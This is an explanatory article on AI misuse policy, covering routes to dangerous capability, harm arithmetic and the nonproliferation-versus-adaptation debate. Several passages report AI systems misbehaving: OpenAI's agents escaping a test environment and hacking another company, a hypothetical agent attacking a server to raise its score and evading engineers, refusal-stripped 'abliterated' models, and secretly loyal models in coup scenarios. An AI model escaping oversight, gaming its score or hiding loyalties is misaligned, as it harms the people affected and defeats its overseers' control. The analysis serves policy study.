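# Misuse of advanced AI by less careful developers, hostile states and non-state actors

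## Who could misuse advanced AI and how they would get it

Misuse of advanced AI means a person or government deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as through fraud, a break-in at a power company or a chemical attack. Most of these systems are general-purpose models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. A few companies build the most capable models, and other companies are some months behind. Governments, criminals and private individuals use models from all of these companies.

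People who worry about advanced AI disagree about who poses the main danger. Some point to the leading companies, because new abilities appear there first and the companies may fail to control what they build. Others consider those companies comparatively careful and worry more about whoever gets the same abilities next. The disagreement is partly factual (about how fast abilities spread, for instance) and partly a result of how each side defines the groups and counts the harm.

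### The four groups

A leading developer is a company whose models are among the most capable in the world. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic clearly qualify in late 2026. A less careful developer tests, safeguards or secures its models less than the leading developers with the strongest practices do. Developers safeguard a model against helping with harm by training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring users and banning accounts. A hostile state is a government that another government treats as an adversary and that could use AI against that government. A non-state actor is a criminal group, a terrorist group or an individual acting independently of any government.

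These groups overlap. A company can lead the field and still be careless, and some hackers work for a state without being part of it. Security researchers often sort attackers by skill instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, uses five tiers, from low-skill attackers working in bulk to operators at the level of a nation state.

The labels "rogue" and "less safety-minded" are both hard to apply. Calling an actor "rogue" assumes that most actors behave well, and people disagree about which ones do. The word is also used for AI systems themselves, as in O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press report *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, about systems that broke out of OpenAI's own testing environment and hacked another AI company. "Less safety-minded" describes a developer's motives, but outsiders can observe only its practices, which may be good in one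 area and poor in another. For example, a company with strict filters may guard its models poorly against thieves. Some people consider it careless to publish a model for anyone to download, but Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, hold that openness alone does not determine how risky a system is. It also matters who applies the label, because companies that call another developer unsafe usually compete with it.

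### Misuse, accident and loss of control

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that people disagree about what counts as harmful, which makes the term political. One of their examples is domestic: the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

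In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Loss of control, in the broad sense, is harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of those who run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the phrase only for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. OpenAI's breakout of July 2026 counts as loss of control only in the broad sense.

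One careless developer could cause all three. A small company might rush out a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) before its next funding round, skipping most of the testing, installing weak filters and giving the agent wide permissions. An extortion gang could then open an account and use the agent to break into businesses (misuse). A hospital could ask it to tidy a database, and it could misread the instruction and delete patient records (an accident). During an internal test, the agent could attack an outside server to raise its score and work around the engineers' attempts to stop it (loss of control). The company would have intended none of this, and better testing might have prevented much of it.

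The pressure in that story also occurs in other fields. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that the terms "misuse" and "accident" both focus attention on the last person or machine in a longer chain of causes, and they want analysts to look at the incentives as well.

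Whether negligence needs its own category is partly a matter of taste. One view discussed in the forum debate *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* is that negligent but unintended events, which fall between accident and misuse, might make up most of the risk of an existential catastrophe. Rohin Shah replied that "accident" already leaves room for blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

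The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters in practice because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AI that reliably pursues its users' goals would reduce the risk of losing control but would also serve users who want to cause a catastrophe. They think many current techniques for making models do what people want plausibly increase the risk of misuse, though they see no reason in principle why every such technique must.

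### Five routes to a capability

The most demanding route is to train a model. An actor needs data, specialised staff and a large stock of AI chips to train and refine the model, and can then decide what it should refuse, if anything. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out practically every criminal group and leaves big companies and states.

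They can buy the chips, rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, or smuggle them where the sale is illegal. American law has barred the sale of many advanced chips to China since 2022. According to a US government statement quoted in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Taiwanese prosecutors say a network got 74 servers with Nvidia chips to China before the coast guard seized another 56. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Nvidia disputes the charges against its employee in that case.

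Downloading a model is far cheaper than training one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own or rented hardware, and change it however they like, including by removing its refusals. The developer cannot recall the file or see what people do with it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", jargon for a model that no longer refuses. That count does not measure how capable those models are. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts those models about six months behind the best American ones.

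The same freedom also helps defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models wrongly flagged the forensic work as an attack.

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student acquires some, but not all, of the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs computing power. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes a small case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen model.

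Companies routinely distil their own models, and the technique is not illegal. The dispute is over covertly distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names those three companies and three others. Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique, and Moonshot has denied using it to build its models.

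Anthropic adds that a student model made this way is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because the filters and monitoring run on the teacher's servers and are not part of the answers the student learns from. But the student's developer can add its own safeguards, so the claim needs checking for each model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim.

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets the leading system without waiting or paying to train it. The thief still needs substantial hardware to run the model and has to remove its refusals. This route suits a capable intelligence service better than a gang. RAND, an American research organisation, grades protection against such theft in five levels, and the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI,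 Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report relied on two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it.

Most people get access to advanced AI by opening an account with a company that hosts a model. The company keeps the weights on its own machines, and the user sends requests over the internet. The company can check who the customer is, refuse or filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close the account. The user gets the model's full capability except for what these safeguards catch, and they don't catch everything. Some attackers avoid bans by using other people's access. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes criminals who run their operations through stolen keys and unprotected servers while the owners pay.

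An actor needs only one of these routes, so closing one may lead actors to use another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites anonymous sources who say that Anthropic's tighter defences pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models. Nobody has published technical evidence for this claim.

### Expected harm, group by group

To compare the groups one needs a common measure. The simplest is the harm to expect from a group in a year:

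$$H = N \times a \times p \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of actors in the group, *a* the chance that a given actor tries that year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds with the AI the actor can reach, and *D* the damage if it succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same factors for cyberattacks, but it counts each actor's attempts per year instead of using the chance that the actor tries.

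The numbers in this table are invented and only show how the sum behaves.

| | Actors | Chance that one tries | Chance of success | Damage | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large state | 1 | 2% | 50% | $1,000 billion | $10 billion |
| 1,000 small groups | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| The same groups with better AI | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | $10 billion | $20 billion |

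With weak AI, the small groups make ten attempts a year between them and almost always fail, so the state's expected harm is ten times theirs. If someone publishes a model that raises the groups' success rate to 20% and nothing else changes, they succeed twice a year on average and do twice the state's expected harm. The groups become the greater threat once their success rate passes 10%. Two people could agree on every other number here and still disagree about whether the state or the small groups are more dangerous, because only one of them expects strong open-weight models to reach amateurs.

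The table gives total harm, some of which would happen without AI. AI's contribution is the uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the other means available. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) accounts for this by estimating the chance of success with and without an AI assistant. If the state would succeed 40% of the time without AI, then AI accounts for only $2 billion of its $10 billion in harm. If the small groups would succeed once in a thousand attempts without AI, nearly all of their $20 billion is uplift. Strong actors tend to show less uplift because they already had other means.

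Estimates of how much AI helps attackers are uncertain. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one type of ransomware attack, and their estimates varied much more on quantities, such as the number of actors and the damage, than on probabilities. For eight other scenarios, the team used language models instead of experts. Across all nine scenarios, it found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and it advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

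The formula also treats its factors as independent, but they aren't. If a model makes attacks easier, more people will try them, so *p* and *a* rise together. If the small groups in the last row also tried twice as often, their harm would rise from $20 billion to $40 billion. Defenders respond too, which pushes *p* back down, but Murray and colleagues left that response out of their models. They also warn that damage probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare catastrophes make up much of the total, which can't be seen from an average. In the invented example, the state has a 1% chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar loss, whatever happens to the small groups. A government that could absorb $20 billion a year but not a trillion at once would have reason to give the state priority even after the small groups overtake it in the ranking.

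The table has no row for less careful developers. When a customer misuses their model, the harm is counted under the customer's group, and the developer's carelessness raises *p*. Loss of control does not fit the formula, because it needs no ill intent. A developer that wishes nobody harm has an *a* of zero and so an expected harm of zero, yet OpenAI's systems hacked another company in July 2026 without OpenAI wanting it. That risk needs a separate calculation, which multiplies the number of developers running sufficiently capable systems by each one's chance of losing control in a year and by the resulting damage. The leading developers are counted first, even if they mean well, because they are the first to run such systems.

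## Preventing the spread of dangerous AI or adapting to it

A government that fears what small groups could do with a strong AI model can try to keep the model away from them, which supporters call nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. Or it can pursue adaptation, which means assuming that the groups will eventually get the model and preparing power companies, hospitals and health services so that attacks fail more often and do less damage. A society that adapts well has resilience, meaning that it can prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whoever has the AI. Few people reject either policy outright, but they disagree about which to rely on more. The choice depends a lot on how long governments can keep strong models away from dangerous groups.

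### Why a few people are enough

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck. His example is the atomic bomb, which happens to need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and some people would have done it.

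His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. The present arrangement, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", has three features:

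- Governments have limited means of preventive policing. They can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that nearly everyone abhors.
- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Most people care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

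Threats of punishment don't deter the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, so preventing an attack depends on keeping the means from all of them. The more harm an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a five-person team that needs a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions, a single success would be enough, and he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

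A short formula shows why the number of actors matters so much:

$$P(\text{at least one attack}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose *n* actors have the capability, and each independently has a chance *p* of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. The chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 1% with ten actors and about 63% with 1,000, although no single actor has become more dangerous. If 1,000 actors keep the capability for five years, the chance exceeds 99%.

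Bostrom suggests that even if making people less inclined to attack halved the "apocalyptic residual" (the people who would cause mass devastation if they could), the risk of such devastation might fall by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everybody, so devastation might take thousands of attackers or just one. If the number needed could lie anywhere across four powers of ten, halving the attackers prevents devastation only when that number falls between the reduced number of attackers and the original one. That interval covers about 7.5% of the range on a logarithmic scale.

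Bostrom favours some controls on access, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. But he points out that such controls fail once the ingredients are everywhere. The remaining option is policing thorough enough to catch every plotter in time, with global governance strong enough that no state opts out. He sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He says such a system could also protect despots from rebellion, and he gives no verdict on whether it would be worth having. He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false.

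### Three pillars of nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a more practical plan to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so the plan limits what they can do rather than trying to change their intentions.

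The plan depends on the claim that attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure. A germ copies itself while researchers work on a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. In power and water systems, the defender has to find every security hole because an attacker needs only one. These systems often run old software with known holes, because the operator can't interrupt the service to update it or the company that wrote it has gone out of business.

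The first of the three pillars is compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips are still at their recorded locations. Manufacturers could also update a chip's firmware, the code closest to the hardware, so that the chip estimates its location from signal delays and shuts down if it is in the wrong country.

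Information security protects model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who might publish weights out of conviction. They consider it implausible to also keep out the best intelligence services. Doing so could take years, and they argue that it would drive away the many Chinese researchers who work at American AI companies. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

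The last pillar, AI security, covers models available to the public. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that, for example, a virologist with a legitimate need could still get access. Governments would test the safeguards. If someone used a model to cause a disaster, the law would presume the developer partly responsible, which would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards without the need for a licensing system.

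Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing them. They argue that terrorists are much more likely than states to make bioweapons, and that nobody can take back weights once they are published. Someone who accepts this argument will worry about a well-meaning developer of open-weight models at least as much as about a hostile spy agency.

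### When a restriction is worth its cost

The case for restricting access to AI doesn't have to cover every dangerous use, because governments and companies can also step in later. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, divides misuse into three stages, called the Misuse Chain. An actor gets the capability, then uses it and does harm, and afterwards faces the consequences while victims seek redress. Sexual deepfakes, for example, can be countered at each stage. A developer can stop its model from producing them, a social media company can stop people from sharing them, and a court can punish whoever made them.

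Measures at the start of the chain tend to also stop people with harmless purposes. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. When they tried OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its filter blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They therefore prefer to act late in the chain where possible. They think restrictions on capabilities are most justified when some or all of these conditions hold: the possible harm is especially large, other measures are not enough on their own, and restricting access would affect few legitimate users.

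By this test, the case for withholding a good writing tool to prevent phishing is weak, because each AI-written phishing email does limited damage and companies can filter them and train staff to spot them. An AI that helps amateurs make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic easily meets the first condition, and it meets the second if vaccines come too late. Whether it meets the third depends on how people access it. A company that hosts its model can restrict the dangerous functions to known laboratories. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose early safety filter users could disable by deleting a few lines of code.

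### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the danger.

Toner's objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever systems are the most advanced at the time, and building those takes enormous computing clusters that governments can find and count. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid. It may cost a fortune when it first appears, but developers soon learn to reproduce it for far less. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class cluster can often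 run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Policies against terrorist misuse have fixed-capability targets, because an amateur who can use AI to make smallpox is just as dangerous if the AI capability is three years old. To keep that capability scarce, a government would have to watch a growing number of people, who would need less and less equipment. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers need so little uranium that the traces in ordinary soil are enough.

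In Bostrom's arithmetic, the number of capable actors, *n*, rises as an ability gets cheaper. Denial is meant to hold *n* down. Adaptation lowers *p*, each actor's chance of a successful attack, by making attempts more likely to fail, and it also reduces the damage when one succeeds. The table shows the chance of at least one successful attack in a year, using invented values of *p* before and after a defensive effort that cuts it tenfold.

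| Actors with the capability | Unprepared society (*p* = 0.1%) | Prepared society (*p* = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Like prevention, adaptation gets harder as more actors gain the capability. A tenfold improvement in defence offsets only a tenfold increase in the number of actors, so defences have to keep improving for as long as the capability spreads, unless defenders find a measure that defeats a whole class of attack.

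Toner calls the time available for this work the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can see clearly that a dangerous capability is coming, and it ends when that capability is widely available. If a company's tests show in January 2027 that its next models will help novices attack water systems, and an open-weight model can do the same in January 2029, water companies have two years to prepare. Toner supports better forecasting, which could start the buffer earlier, and delays in releasing open versions, which could end it later. She thought one buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats.

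For computer security, she suggests using the buffer to help infrastructure companies rework their defences, build the best models into widely used security software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these as rough examples of the kind of effort she means.

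### What adaptation involves

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. It sorts adaptation measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign state.

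The manufacturer can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' names and contact details, and the state can threaten punishment (avoidance). If the emails arrive anyway, training staff and requiring a colleague to approve access to sensitive files may stop the theft (defence). If the thief still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones reduce what the buyer learns (remedy). None of these measures depends on which AI model the criminal used or on whether anyone tried to restrict it.

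Bernardi and colleagues compare managing the risks of advanced AI to climate policy, which tries both to cut emissions and to prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They would keep controls on capabilities but argue that these aren't enough on their own, because some developers release models without safeguards, users can cheaply remove safeguards from open-weight models, and thieves may steal closed ones. They also consider it undesirable to police ever smaller developers, which would be difficult anyway. Preparation makes it safer to let useful capabilities spread. For example, if companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, a student can ask a model about viruses at less risk to everyone else.

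Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, criticize efforts to prevent the spread of dangerous AI in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of such action. It restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies and users who aren't causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance by emergency decree. They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these marks it has.

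The three pillars look milder by these criteria than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Licences for chip sales restrict honest buyers before any harm occurs, but an agency that already controls exports can administer them, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the existing chip controls modest. They worry that if dangerous abilities keep spreading, a government set on denial will have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the publication of research. They ask supporters of denial to say in advance where they would stop. AI also won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so powers a government takes for AI may become permanent.

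They add that denial is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and a society that had relied on denial would be unprepared. Hendrycks and colleagues would dispute the word "single", since they propose many overlapping measures so that one layer catches what another misses. This works within a pillar, where a filter may still block a dangerous request that the model's training fails to stop. But the pillars largely guard different routes to a capability, and an attacker needs only one route. If someone publishes a dangerous model that runs on ordinary hardware, the attacker doesn't need smuggled chips, stolen weights or an account with the developer. The charge of brittleness is fair in that case, which is also the one Hendrycks and colleagues most want to prevent.

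### Are the actors independent?

The formula for *n* actors holds only if each one acts independently and nothing affects them all at once. Neither condition holds well. Bostrom expects one attack to make others more likely, because it gives everyone the idea. If each attack inspired half a further attack on average, there would be two attacks in total for every initial one (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). But governments also respond, and arrests or emergency repairs after the first attack could make a second one harder.

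Actors also depend on the same tools. For example, 1,000 groups might be waiting for the same open-weight model, with a 10% chance that the model is good enough for an attack. If it is, each group has a 1% chance of succeeding that year; otherwise none can. The average chance per group is still 0.1%, and the expected number of attacks is still one. But the chance of at least one attack falls from 63% to about 10%, and when attacks happen, there are about ten.

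Whether that is better depends on the kind of harm. If a single release of a germ could cause a global catastrophe, a 10% chance is better than a 63% chance. For attacks on power grids it may be worse, because a country that can repair one grid may not be able to repair ten in the same month. Dependence between actors therefore weakens the many-actors argument most in biology, where its supporters rely on it most, and makes adaptation harder in computer security.

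The value of *p* matters even more, and nobody has measured it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that nothing deters. At one in a million, a random group of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of including such a person, and a random group of a million has a 63% chance. People who seek out a weapon aren't a random group, so the chance for a small group of users could be much higher. But many who want to do harm will fail for lack of skill, money or patience. The formula shows that wide access can turn a tiny individual risk into a large collective one, but not how close the world is to that point.

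### Can adaptation keep up?

Toner doubts that her strategy would work if progress were very fast. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, together with economic upheaval and a confrontation between great powers, she is not optimistic about society's chances. She also describes a case with no buffer, in which someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Bostrom similarly worries about warning time. A laboratory might publish a result that looks harmless, and a week later a blogger might explain how to use it to kill people.

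Supporters of adaptation disagree about how much time there is. In 2025, Toner wrote that openly available models match private ones after a lag of months or years. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most. The short gap is a good argument against trying to deny access, as they say, but it also weakens the case for adaptation that begins only when a warning arrives. No government can replace the software in its water systems or develop a new antiviral in three months. If they are right about the gap, the useful measures are those that can start before anyone knows which capability is coming. Several of their proposals can, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps against any attacker who needs to buy it, with or without AI.

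Kapoor and Narayanan base their confidence about computer security on experience with earlier bug-finding tools. For years, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs have found flaws far faster than any person could. Attackers can download these programs for free, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough and that teenagers once took down major websites. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk now.

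That list includes power grids, and Hendrycks and colleagues also think critical infrastructure is at a disadvantage because so much of it runs on outdated software. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can hold up better. The two sides mostly agree about which systems are weak, and both want to strengthen them, but they disagree about how far to rely on restricting access in the meantime. The success of bug-hunting tools at well-run software companies is poor evidence that a rural hospital with no security staff could catch up quickly.

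Adaptation is harder in biology because the damage spreads. If one hospital in a thousand leaves a hole in its network, the others can keep working, but an outbreak that results from one DNA supplier failing to screen its orders can reach everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker must also obtain materials and equipment and have practical laboratory skill, so defenders have several chances to interfere. The dispute depends more on how strong those barriers are than on general claims about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

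Another weakness of adaptation, which its advocates acknowledge, is that governments act slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of added veto points and procedure for the American government's trouble carrying out ordinary policy. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They fear that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage would be permanent.

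Toner sees the number of people involved in adaptation as an advantage, since cities, companies and individuals can start without waiting for a treaty or for Washington. She is right about that, but voluntary effort will tend to protect those who already have money and expertise, while the places that most need help depend on government. Denial also requires capable governments, because tracking chips around the world takes competent inspectors and foreign cooperation. Bostrom notes that states can take decades to agree even when all of them accept that the danger is real. A government too weak to update its hospitals' computers might still manage to regulate five AI companies, though it would struggle to regulate five thousand.

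Toner's argument for adaptation also covers only misuse. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that act against human wishes, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case between the two, in which one person deliberately releases a powerful AI agent with no safeguards and tells it to survive and spread. The intent is human, but the danger no longer depends on what that person can do. If such an agent became possible, the many-actors argument would fully apply, and it is hard to say what a society could stockpile to defend itself.

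### How long a delay, and at what price

Nearly everyone in this debate wants some delay. Toner supports keeping new capabilities private for a while before open versions appear. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricted access may help in the short run, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. Bostrom thinks buying "a little time" can help even if people will eventually develop every dangerous technology. Toner describes Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent the spread indefinitely, but in the expert version of their paper they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution". They value the time it gives for strengthening infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment, which are also on Toner's list.

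Part of the disagreement over nonproliferation is about how its advocates present their case. When Toner presses them, she finds that many want a delay of a year or two. They often fear losing control of AI at least as much as they fear terrorists, and they expect progress to be so fast that this delay would cover the critical period. She suspects they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, and she thinks this hurts their credibility.

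There is still disagreement about how long a delay can last. If costs fall as fast as Toner describes, a restriction on a fixed capability becomes mostly ineffective within a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful because AI still depends on chips, which are physical objects that few companies make, and they expect more computing power to keep producing better models. That is a good reason to think governments can limit who builds the most advanced systems, and Toner agrees, but it is a weaker reason to think they can keep last year's abilities from a small group with a few computers.

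Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability restricts liberty more the longer it goes on. Hendrycks and colleagues propose banning open-weight models at the level of an expert virologist. This partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where denial would stop, because the ban covers one capability and leaves other open models alone. At first it would bind a handful of companies, which could still offer the model to approved scientists. If the same ability later became cheap enough for a university department or a hobbyist to train, enforcing the ban would mean watching thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who thinks one failure could kill a tenth of humanity may accept that, but someone who expects vaccines, screening and the difficulty of laboratory work to contain most attacks has good reason to let the ban lapse by then.

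## Restraining the leading developers or keeping the careful ones ahead

A ban on open-weight models that match an expert virologist would still let the companies that build the most capable systems keep developing them. Some people think those companies need restraint most. Others would rather keep the careful ones ahead, as protection against whoever develops such systems next, and a third group wants every developer to stop.

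### The case for restraining the leaders

Dangerous abilities tend to appear first at a leading developer, sometimes as a by-product of ordinary commercial work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) explains that such skills emerge when developers train models to be software engineers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect something similar in biology, where the leading companies want AI to speed up research and will probably end up with models that can also help criminals and hostile states design weapons. OpenAI's Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Such an ability is easiest to keep from extortion gangs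 before anyone has built it.

Developers behind the leaders also benefit from the leaders' work. They distil the leaders' models, read their research and see what is possible from their products. If the followers mostly imitate, slowing a few leaders slows everyone and gives hospitals and water companies longer to prepare. But if the followers could make the same progress alone, restraint mainly lets them catch up.

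There is also a practical argument for restraining the leading developers, since they are few and within reach of the law. In early June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, Leicht and Phillips-Robins write, the administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. No government could impose such restrictions on a gang, or on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

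The same episode is also a warning about how governments use this power. The administration shut off Mythos over a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common in many openly available models. If so, the ban did little to protect anyone. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that approval may depend at least as much on a company's relations with the White House as on safety. They also think a company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model might hesitate to report it, for fear of a crackdown. A government that checks models only before release will also miss dangers from companies' internal use, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

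### Misuse by the leaders and their governments

The people who control the leading systems could misuse them too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a head of state or the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems that obey only him would no longer need their cooperation.

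Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. Someone inside a company could train a model to appear law-abiding while serving one person, and the model might pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build. A small group could also keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else can.

Strong actors tend to gain less uplift from AI, but seizing power may be an exception, because a president who commands an army still can't be sure that the soldiers will fire on a crowd.

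Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that include auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several companies and several branches of government access to the strongest systems. The second conflicts with keeping one careful company far ahead, because a bigger lead means more exclusive access. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

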